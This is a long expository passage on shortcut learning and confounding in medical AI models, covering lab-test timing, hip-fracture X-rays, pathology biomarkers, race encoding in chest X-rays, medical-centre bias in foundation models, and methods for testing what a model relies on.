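Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the result and the timing of a laboratory test predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. Timing, which reflects clinicians' decisions about when to test, included the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. The study used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year, and covered 272 kinds of test. For 174 of these, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing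 was the better predictor for 118 of those 174.

The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows how this can happen.

| Circumstances of the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | abnormally low | 97.4% |
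| At least a year after the previous test | abnormally high | 95.3% |

A normal result at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors rarely order tests at 4 am unless the patient is very ill. For 233 of the 272 kinds of test, whether a patient had the test was associated with whether they survived, regardless of the result. Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with a lower one, including cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour.

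The figures show that a model given raw hospital records has access to doctors' judgement as well as to the patient's chemistry. They come from simple statistical models that each used one kind of test, so timing might not predict better than a full set of results.

A laboratory record stores the time in a separate column, but an image can contain similar information in its pixels, as Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture according to the radiologists' notes. They extracted features with a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced them to ten numbers per X-ray, and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to predict each of 20 variables. All 20 were predictable to some extent, with an AUC of 1.00 for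 the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

A separate model that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the request, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested whether the image model had detected fractures at all. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient in similar circumstances, so that the circumstances no longer predicted the label.

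| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar hospital variables | 0.52 |

By the last row, the model was no better than guessing. It had predicted fractures from the circumstances of the patient and the scan. Matching by age and sex, the variables most likely to be available in a public dataset, would have missed almost all of this confounding. Matching by symptoms also evened out the fracture rate on the two busiest scanners, which is consistent with staff sending patients with different symptoms to different machines.

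Some networks can detect hip fractures even after matching. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a network from Adelaide by William Gale and others, and its AUC was 0.99 with and without matching. That network first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model used the whole X-ray, shrunk to 299 by 299, and its features had not been trained on X-rays. It may therefore have lost much of the detail of a fracture, leaving it with little to use except information correlated with fractures.

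The Adelaide data also had more carefully checked labels, weaker links between fractures and circumstances, and fewer recorded variables to match on, so the comparison can't separate the causes. But the result fits controlled experiments, where networks relied on spurious features most when the core feature was hard to extract.

### Biomarkers that occur together

The last kind of confound comes from the biology of the disease, so better scanners and cleaner records would not remove it. A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories usually measure biomarkers with molecular tests, but researchers have trained networks to predict them more cheaply from microscope images of stained tissue, which pathologists already prepare for most cancers.

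*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that predict molecular biomarkers from images of tumour tissue, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Many of the biomarkers were correlated with one another and with the tumour's grade, a pathologist's assessment of how abnormal the tissue looks. The networks had learned mixtures of these signals, and their accuracy in predicting one biomarker depended on the patient's status for others.

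The clearest example comes from colorectal cancer, where some tumours have a mutation in the BRAF gene that drives cells to multiply. Some also have microsatellite instability (MSI), in which a faulty repair system lets errors build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. Tumours with MSI often have the BRAF mutation, while other colorectal tumours rarely do. If MSI changes the look of the tissue more than the mutation does, a network trained to predict the mutation can lower its loss by detecting MSI. It will then tend to raise false alarms for patients who have MSI without the mutation and miss patients who have the mutation without MSI.

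Confusing MSI with the BRAF mutation matters because the treatments differ. Dawood and colleagues explain in their replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* that MSI predicts a good response to drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour. For the BRAF mutation, doctors use drugs that block the mutated protein and related growth signals. A network that confuses the two could have a high AUC across all patients and still point to the wrong drug.

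Dawood and colleagues looked for such mixtures by measuring accuracy again within subgroups. If a network detects BRAF itself, it should still work among patients who all have MSI. The AUC for BRAF dropped substantially when they separated patients by MSI status, and so did the AUC for MSI when they separated patients by BRAF status. In breast cancer, the AUC for TP53 mutations was 0.84 across all patients, but about 0.73 for models trained and tested within a single grade. Another model predicted whether breast tumours had the oestrogen receptor, a protein that hormone treatments target. Among white patients, its AUC was 0.85 overall and 0.66 for the lowest grade.

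Even a good model's AUC should fall somewhat when the analysis is restricted to tumours of one grade. These tumours look more alike, so they are harder to rank, and a model trained on one grade has fewer examples. The drop in AUC therefore doesn't measure exactly how much a model relied on grade.

A model for predicting TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer had an AUC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in the collection used to develop it, but only 0.36, worse than guessing, among those in a second, outside collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less common in the second. That can't be the whole explanation, since all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade, although tumours of the same grade can still vary in how abnormal they look.

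After a reviewer asked whether the particular networks caused the problem, the researchers repeated the analysis with features from TITAN, a foundation model, meaning a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. TITAN's training data included 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. The researchers also trained a model to predict all the biomarkers at once, so that it could learn how they relate. The same pattern appeared in both cases, so the correlations in the labels are a more likely cause than the choice of network.

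The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, tumour grade alone. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports accuracy scores for some biomarkers of just over 80% with deep learning and about 75% with grade. This suggests that the networks add only about five percentage points to what a pathologist already knows, and that they extract much less molecular information from the tissue than a comparison with guessing would imply.

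### When the same correlation helps and when it misleads

A network that predicts BRAF partly from MSI may still be useful for deciding which tumours to send for molecular testing first, because a wrong prediction would delay a test that would then correct it. It would be dangerous if doctors used it to choose a drug. Dawood and colleagues similarly accept such models for triage with confirmatory testing, but not as a replacement for the tests.

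A hospital could reasonably let a model use chest drains to count how many of last year's patients had a pneumothorax, since doctors seldom insert one without a reason. The same model fails in the emergency department because doctors insert the drain only after making the diagnosis that the prediction is meant to inform.

The timing of a test can mislead a model even when that information is available early. Agniel and colleagues argue that the hour of a test is a real signal, which researchers should model openly rather than discard as noise. A hospital could use it to identify high-risk patients. But the hour doesn't affect anyone's health. If the hospital began testing every patient at 4 am, the hour would stop predicting anything, and a model that relied on it would give false warnings about healthy patients. Treatment can also distort predictions of risk. In Rich Caruana's example, asthma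 seemed to protect pneumonia patients because doctors treated those with asthma more intensively.

The effect of a confound also depends on who uses the prediction. In a 2018 preprint of the hip fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues argued that a model acting on its own can benefit from patient and hospital variables, whether or not anyone knows that it uses them. But a radiologist who combines the model's score with the patient's history may count the same information twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall triples the odds. A patient who has fallen then has a risk of about 8.5%. If the model has already raised its score because of signs of the fall in the image, and the radiologist triples the odds again, the estimate becomes 22%.

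The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 for a model that learned from both together and above the 0.79 for the patient's details alone. But AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be high even when the risk estimates a radiologist would act on are wrong.

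The same mark can be an artefact or a clinical confound, depending on why it predicts the disease. Many of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners because the patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so signs of a portable scanner indicated how ill a patient was. In the photoacoustic experiment, the researchers created the correlation between device and disease by how they selected patients, so the device's marks carried no information about anyone outside the dataset.

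A designer working with laboratory records can leave out the timing column if they decide that timing is misleading. This isn't possible with an X-ray, because the scanner, the urgency of the request and the patient's age and sex all affect the same pixels as the fracture. A network trained only to detect fractures can learn to use all of these factors.

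## Race, sex and hospital of origin in learned representations

A network may not need a patient's sex to detect fractures, but training doesn't remove that information, because the loss depends only on the network's fracture predictions. Men's and women's bones differ in size and density, so features that respond to bone usually carry some information about sex. A representation of several hundred numbers can hold a lot of this kind of information.

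Researchers test for such information with a probe. They freeze a trained network, replace its last layer with a new one, and train only that layer to predict the patient's sex, race or hospital. If the probe works on new patients, the representation encodes the attribute. But this doesn't show that the original last layer used it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and

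*disease score = 2 × h₁*

*scanner score = 3 × h₂*

The probe may identify the scanner perfectly even though changing h₂ does not change the disease score. If the disease score were 2 × h₁ + h₂, the probe would be just as accurate, but the scanner would affect the diagnosis.

### Recognising race from an X-ray

Radiologists cannot normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can. The group's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes the experiments. The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. The table gives the AUC for recognising Black patients.

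| Images used for training | Patients | AUC, same source | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 65,079 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 64,740 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory (Atlanta) | 113,818 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Chest CT, lung screening trial | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays, Emory | 980 | 0.92 | not tested |

The researchers trained these networks to predict race, but a further experiment used a network trained only to detect disease in the Boston X-rays. A probe on its frozen representation identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, White patients with 0.84 and Asian patients with 0.80.

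Banerjee and colleagues then looked for what made race predictable from the images. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers also capped the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, but the AUC for predicting race from the images stayed at 0.94 or above.

They also filtered the images to separate slow changes in brightness, which make up the large shapes, from rapid ones, which make up edges and texture. Networks trained only on the slow changes did well until the images were visibly blurred, while those trained only on the rapid changes did well long after the radiologists in the group could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better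 than chance.

Dividing the images into nine squares did not trace the racial information to a single region either. With any one square blanked out, the AUC for recognising White patients was 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square left, it ranged from 0.60 for the bottom middle to 0.88 for the top middle.

So the signal is spread over most of the image and over coarse and fine detail. This does not show whether it comes from patients' bodies or from the way hospitals take X-rays, since Zech and colleagues had found that most small regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. Banerjee and colleagues argue that equipment is not the whole explanation, because the networks worked at other hospitals and because all patients in Boston and Stanford had their X-rays in the same places by the same process. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because scanners can differ within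 one hospital, as they did between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department. Success at other hospitals is better evidence, but it would not rule out a practice common to American hospitals.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study of heart ultrasound, reached a different conclusion. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and those results transferred poorly. The paper attributes their limited success with race to known confounders. For example, if the Black patients in a dataset are younger on average, a network that can estimate age can use it to help predict race. Ultrasound and X-rays differ too much for this to explain the X-ray results, whose source remains unknown.

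Not knowing the source makes the information hard to remove and its effects hard for doctors to notice. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a probe on the model's features predicted age, sex and race from 480 chest X-rays more accurately than three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience. A radiologist who sees only the image might therefore not notice that a model makes most of its mistakes on one group.

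### The hospital in a slide of tissue

Most pathology foundation models learn from microscope images of stained tissue without diagnostic labels. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method, which takes ten crops of a small patch of tissue and trains the network to give them similar representations. All ten crops have the same stain, so the network can easily match them by the shade of the dye. Developers randomly vary the colours to discourage this, but laboratories also differ in how they cut and scan tissue.

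de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten public models encoded the medical centre. They chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centres, which gave 20 combinations with data. From each combination they took ten slides, and from each slide ten patches, for 2,000 patches in all.

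Their robustness index looks at the patches whose representations are closest to a given patch, its nearest neighbours:

*R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)*

The counts cover the 50 nearest neighbours (k = 50) of every patch, added up over the whole dataset. As a small example, take one patch of breast cancer from centre A and its ten nearest neighbours:

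| | From centre A | From another centre |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 1 |
| Another cancer | 3 | 2 |

Five neighbours share the cancer and seven share the centre, so R is 5/7, or 0.71. In the real dataset, pairs of patches with the same cancer are exactly as common as pairs from the same centre, so a representation that placed patches at random would score about 1. A score below 1 means that the centre influences which patches end up close together more than the cancer does.

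Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the older Phikon's 0.84. A simple classifier applied to Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre correctly for 99.3% of patches and the cancer for 83%. The centre could also be predicted from Virchow2's representations with about 96% accuracy, but cancer type had more influence on which patches were neighbours.

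de Jong and colleagues also checked whether the centre caused mistakes. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then looked at the neighbours that had voted for a wrong answer. For breast and colon cancer, which had data from all five centres, about a fifth of these should come from the patch's own centre if centres don't matter. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

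A nearest-neighbour vote uses every number in the representation, whereas a trained last layer can give little weight to features that encode the medical centre. In reply to this objection, the researchers showed that a trained classifier was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the vote had misclassified because of their medical centre. This suggests that the centre affects trained classifiers too, but some patches may be hard to classify by any method.

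De Jong and colleagues also considered a broader objection, that a method that learns without labels is supposed to record whatever differs between images, and that users can remove the hospital's influence afterwards. They doubt that anyone can remove it cleanly. Different centres treat different patients, so the directions in a representation that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode disease.

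### A revised index and its critics

The first robustness index counts neighbours that share both the cancer and the centre in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards 1. If the breast cancer patch had 40 such neighbours instead of four, R would be 41/43, or 0.95, even though the numbers of neighbours sharing only the cancer or only the centre would be unchanged.

PathoROB, a public benchmark from a group that includes de Jong, leaves these neighbours out. It also drops neighbours that share neither attribute. Its index is

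*RI = SO / (SO + OS)*

where SO counts neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. In the example, RI is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and it stays at 0.25 however many neighbours share both. On the same neighbours, RI is above 0.5 exactly when R is above 1, because both conditions mean that SO is larger than OS.

BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, reports results for 20 models on about 100,000 patches covering 28 biological classes and 34 centres. All 20 had robustness deficits, and a patch's centre could be predicted from their representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one test, a model that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue classified a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal, with high confidence.

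*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to rise with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69). More recent scores collected by Li and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data only partly explains the differences.

| Model | Training slides | Breast cancer spread (Camelyon) | Several cancers (TCGA) | Oesophagus (Tolkach) |
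|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 |
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 |

HERO did best on all three datasets, although it was trained on less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2. Its developers limited how often common kinds of tissue appeared in training but did not isolate the effect of doing so. Fine-tuning can also improve existing models. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

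The scores depend heavily on the dataset. UNI's features appear to be organised almost entirely by hospital on Camelyon and almost entirely by biology on the oesophagus slides. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) argue in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that the index itself is unreliable on data like Camelyon's.

- It counts neighbours without regard to how close they are.
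- It gives one number for a whole dataset, which can hide a group of patches on which the model does badly.
- It ignores any patch that has no SO or OS neighbours among its k nearest.

The last of these matters most on Camelyon. PathoROB finds the number of neighbours that best predicts the biological class for each model, then sets k to the median across models, which is 11 on Camelyon. But a patch's closest neighbours in that dataset nearly always share both its class and its centre, and the first informative neighbour typically comes at about rank 149. For every model, fewer than half the patches counted towards the score, and for UNI fewer than a tenth did.

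Grisi and colleagues propose searching outwards from each patch until there are five neighbours of each informative type. If d(SO) and d(OS) are the average distances to the two sets, the patch's margin is

*margin = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))*

A positive margin means that patches of the same tissue class from other centres are closer than patches of another class from the same centre. On Camelyon, the median margin ran from −0.44 for the model Hibou-L to 0.20 for the models Virchow2 and CONCH. A margin of 0.20 means that the patches of another class from the same centre are 1.5 times as far away as the patches of the same class from other centres.

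The new measure ranks the models almost as the old one did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon, but it is more useful for finding weak spots. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but the centre matters at least as much as the biology for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 22% with CONCH. In every model, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin. Like both versions of the index, the margin works only for confounders that somebody has labelled.

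### Encoded or used?

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, pointed out that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses a patient's race or sex to make its predictions. They studied networks trained on two of the chest X-ray collections that Gichoya and colleagues had used. They combined probes with other methods, including resampling the test patients, which can show how much of a difference in accuracy comes from the make-up of the groups, and inspecting how the representations of different groups were distributed.

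*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used this kind of inspection to compare a foundation model with a network trained on the Stanford X-rays. Men and women differed clearly along all four main directions of variation in the foundation model, but did not visibly differ along any in the other network.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) objects that even a clear separation between groups does not show whether the last layer uses it. The paper compares the last layer's weights with those of a probe. If a is the list of weights for the diagnosis and b the list for the scanner, their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

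*alignment = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)*

In the opening example, the weights were (2, 0) for the disease and (0, 3) for the scanner, which gives an alignment of 0. If the disease score were instead 2 × h₁ + h₂, the alignment would be 0.45. Before the comparison, the method discards directions in which the representations hardly vary.

The researchers tried the method on fetal ultrasound images. A network learned to distinguish four views (head, abdomen, femur and thorax) with 95.8% accuracy, and a probe could identify the scanner from the network's representation with an AUC of 0.914. Yet the alignment between views and scanners was close to zero. When the researchers built a training set in which about 70% of the images of each view came from one scanner, alignment rose, most clearly in a network also trained to recognise the scanner. On a balanced set, alignment stayed near zero.

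They also examined an existing model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights were moderately aligned with those for cervical length, an established sign of risk, and only weakly with those for the scanner.

High alignment does not show which attribute the model is using as a proxy for the other. Low alignment does not prove independence either, because features can be correlated. If h₁ and h₂ tend to rise together, the disease score will differ between scanners even though the two lists of weights are at right angles. The paper warns that a model with low alignment can still fail on a new scanner, for instance because the anatomy looks different in its images.

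Another approach is to remove the attribute from the representation and measure the effect on classification. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 230,697 of the Boston X-rays. They predicted each number in the representation from an attribute such as sex, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new classifier on what was left. The table shows the average fall in AUC across ten findings.

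| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read was among the least useful. An attribute's usefulness depended mainly on how strongly it was associated with the finding among these patients.

The experiment has two limitations. First, the procedure removes only information that a weighted sum can recover, and a small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining numbers with an AUC of 0.97. However, a stronger, non-linear removal of five attributes gave the same ranking. Second, the classifier was retrained after each removal, so it may have compensated by using other features. The experiment therefore shows that a good classifier can do without race, but not whether the original classifier used it.

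### Encoding and unequal errors

If models use demographic information, those that encode more of it should treat groups less equally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this mainly on chest X-rays, and also on photographs of skin and retinas. They measured fairness by comparing groups on errors that delay treatment. For most tasks, the gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. Gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

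One study trained networks with different settings for each task and measured how well a probe could predict age, race or sex from each network's representations. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger performance gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise X-rays with no finding, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect pneumothorax. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* uses the same kind of comparison to test for shortcut learning.

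One plausible mechanism is that an enlarged heart is more common in old age, so a network that uses age will tend to miss it in the young. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can encode an attribute without using it, and a correlation across networks could have another cause. For example, some training settings might make a network rely more on easily learned features, which could increase both how strongly it encodes the attribute and how unequal its errors are between groups.

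Their results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age from the representations and found that the gaps between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow. The difference may be partly due to the measures used. Kim and colleagues compared AUCs. If a network lowers every score for one group by the same amount, the ranking within that group, and so its AUC, stays the same, but more of the group's sick patients fall below the threshold and go undiagnosed. Yang and colleagues' measure would detect this. The interventions also differed, since Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, while Kim and colleagues did not change how the representations were trained.

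Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston networks on X-rays from other institutions. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals.

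Special training methods could close most of the gaps in Boston, but the networks that were fairest there were not reliably the fairest elsewhere. The networks that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A likely reason is that a network can balance its errors by shifting one group's scores, and a shift that suits Boston's patients may be wrong for another hospital's.

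### What a decodable attribute proves

When a representation encodes the medical centre, a classifier can use the centre as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the harm depends on how well the centre predicts the diagnosis in the training data. Grisi and colleagues showed this by training simple classifiers on the frozen representations of 20 pathology models while making the centre an increasingly good predictor of the diagnosis. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy. On patches from the same centres, the rank correlation between a model's median margin and how well it kept its accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 across datasets. On new centres it was 0.64 to 0.85, probably because unfamiliar slides cause other errors too.

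A model that strongly encodes a sample's origin can also perform well. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate biopsies from nine patients, one slide each. HistoEncoder, which had been trained only on prostate tissue, encoded the slide of origin most strongly. The slide could be identified from its features with 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. HistoEncoder was also the best at grading tissue on a slide it had not seen, scoring 60% compared with 47% for Virchow2. Nine slides from one hospital are too few to rank the models.

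A successful probe shows that the information is available to any classifier built on the representation, but not that a particular classifier uses it or that its use harms patients. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since a small neural network may still detect it. To determine whether a diagnostic model relies on race or hospital of origin, researchers need evidence about its predictions, such as how they change when the attribute changes and the disease does not.

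## How to find out what a medical model relies on

Testing a model on images held out at random from the training collection detects memorisation but not shortcuts, because a random split puts the same correlations in the training and test sets. If the green-rim rule is right for 90% of a team's retinal photographs, it will be right for about 90% of the test photographs too, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of that figure more precise.

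A shortcut can raise a model's test score. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Alexander Brown and colleagues trained networks on the NIH chest X-rays to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They also made a biased version of the data by preferentially dropping older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one. The average AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, presumably because age was now a better clue in the test images too. But the gaps in error rates between ages also grew sharply. A developer who compared only the AUCs would have chosen the networks trained on the biased data.

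### New hospitals and separate subgroups

A test can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation behind it. External validation may do this by using patients from hospitals where the correlation is weaker or absent. But accuracy can also drop for other reasons, as results in *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. The table gives AUCs for a network trained only on NIH X-rays and for Ark+, a foundation model whose training data covered several of the collections in the table.

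| Finding | Model | NIH | Boston | Stanford | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | NIH only | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Pneumonia | Ark+ | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Lung mass | NIH only | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Lung mass | Ark+ | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

For pneumonia, the NIH network did little better than guessing in Boston and Stanford. At Stanford, Ark+ did almost as well as on the NIH images, so the X-rays there contain usable signs of pneumonia that the NIH network failed to use. In Boston, Ark+ did badly too. Pneumonia may be harder to predict there for any model, for instance because the labels are less reliable. Most of the drop for lung masses is also common to both models. A second model that has already seen data from the new hospital therefore makes an external test much easier to interpret. (The NIH figures are probably somewhat too high, because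 the models' training data may have included some of the test images.)

A stable AUC at a new hospital, like the NIH network's in Spain, doesn't rule out shortcuts, because hospitals share practices such as treating patients with chest drains.

Another way to break a correlation is to test within groups of patients for whom the suspected clue is the same. Suppose a model can tell two hospitals apart but can hardly recognise the disease. Hospital A sends 400 X-rays, 200 of them from ill patients, and hospital B sends 1,600, 16 of them from ill patients. The AUC is calculated over pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and the table breaks it down by which hospital each patient comes from.

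| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40,000 | 0.55 |
| A | B | 316,800 | 1.00 |
| B | A | 3,200 | 0.00 |
| B | B | 25,344 | 0.55 |
| All | All | 385,344 | 0.92 |

The model is close to guessing within each hospital, despite its high overall AUC of 0.92. More than 80% of the pairs used to calculate that AUC consist of an ill patient from hospital A and a healthy one from hospital B, and the model gets these right by recognising the hospital.

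Small subgroups make such results uncertain. With 16 ill patients, the 0.55 for hospital B has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.4 to 0.7. The test also works only for recorded attributes. Some drop within subgroups is normal when their members look alike, as with the single-grade tumours that Dawood and colleagues compared.

### Changing how much a network encodes

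If a network's error rates differ between age groups, the network may be using age as a shortcut, or the disease may just look different in older people. Finding that the network's representation encodes age isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Researchers can try to tell them apart with shortcut testing, in which they change how strongly networks encode age and measure whether fairness also changes.

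Brown and colleagues gave each network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age, both computed from the same features. The weights that produce those features change by

*−step size × (gradient of the diagnosis loss + s × gradient of the age loss)*

With s = 0, the network is trained only to predict the diagnosis. A positive s favours features that predict age, and a negative s discourages them. The researchers used 25 values of s and trained five networks with each.

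They then used a probe to measure how well each network's features predicted age. The average error ranged from roughly 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, the error from always guessing the average age. They measured unfairness by how much the rates of correct and false alarms varied with age. The table gives the rank correlation between the age error and unfairness. A negative value means that networks with less information about age were fairer.

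| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | none | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

The test indicated a strong shortcut where the researchers had strengthened the correlation, and none where they had removed it. They also compared networks trained on the balanced and biased data that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe would have given the same result for both groups. However, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age for the networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

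In a set of skin photographs, people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it, and the networks were much worse at detecting acne in older patients. But changing how strongly the networks encoded age had no significant effect on this gap. The gap probably had another cause, so removing age from the features would not reliably close it.

The method requires training 125 networks, which a hospital that buys a finished model cannot do. It also tests only one recorded attribute at a time. Removing information about age from the features can also remove useful information about the disease, and the researchers excluded networks whose AUC fell below 0.8. They count the use of age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy, and users have to decide how large an improvement is considerable.

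### Editing the image

Editing an X-ray allows a more direct comparison, because the patient, the scanner and the hospital stay the same. RoentMod combines RoentGen, a program that generates chest X-rays from text, with a standard editing method. The method adds noise to an existing X-ray and then removes the noise step by step, guided by a description of the finding to add. Ideally, the new X-ray shows the same patient with, say, a hernia.

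The test compares a model's scores before and after the edit. If the edit adds only a hernia, the score for hernia should rise and the scores for unrelated findings should stay about the same. Cooke and colleagues edited Boston X-rays that showed no disease and ran them through four existing models. In every model, adding one finding changed the scores for others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. It seems to have partly learned to recognise sick patients in general.

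This conclusion depends on the edits being accurate. Two radiologists rated 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small nodules, from the rest of the study. More seriously, an enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images in which RoentMod was supposed to add fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images with other added findings. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on these images may have been right. A higher hernia score after adding fluid is better evidence of a shortcut, because the edits seldom introduced medically unrelated findings.

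A second experiment supports the researchers' interpretation. Adding edited images to the NIH training data raised the AUC for hernia in Spain from 0.78 to 0.90, and for an enlarged heart at Stanford from 0.73 to 0.80. The AUC for lung masses in Spain fell slightly. If the models had only been reacting to flaws in the edited images, training on such images would probably not have improved results on real X-rays from other hospitals. Some of the gain may also come from the Boston X-rays RoentGen had learned from, since its edits could pass on information from data the original network never had.

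Editing images works only for changes that somebody thinks of and a generator can produce. A generator can add a lung mass, but nobody knows which changes to an X-ray would alter the information about race that networks detect.

### Heat maps

A heat map shows which parts of an image most influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method, takes the grids of feature values from one of a network's last convolutional layers and weights each grid by how much the prediction would change if the grid's values rose. It then adds the weighted grids together, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Heat maps highlighted markers and image edges in the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues studied.

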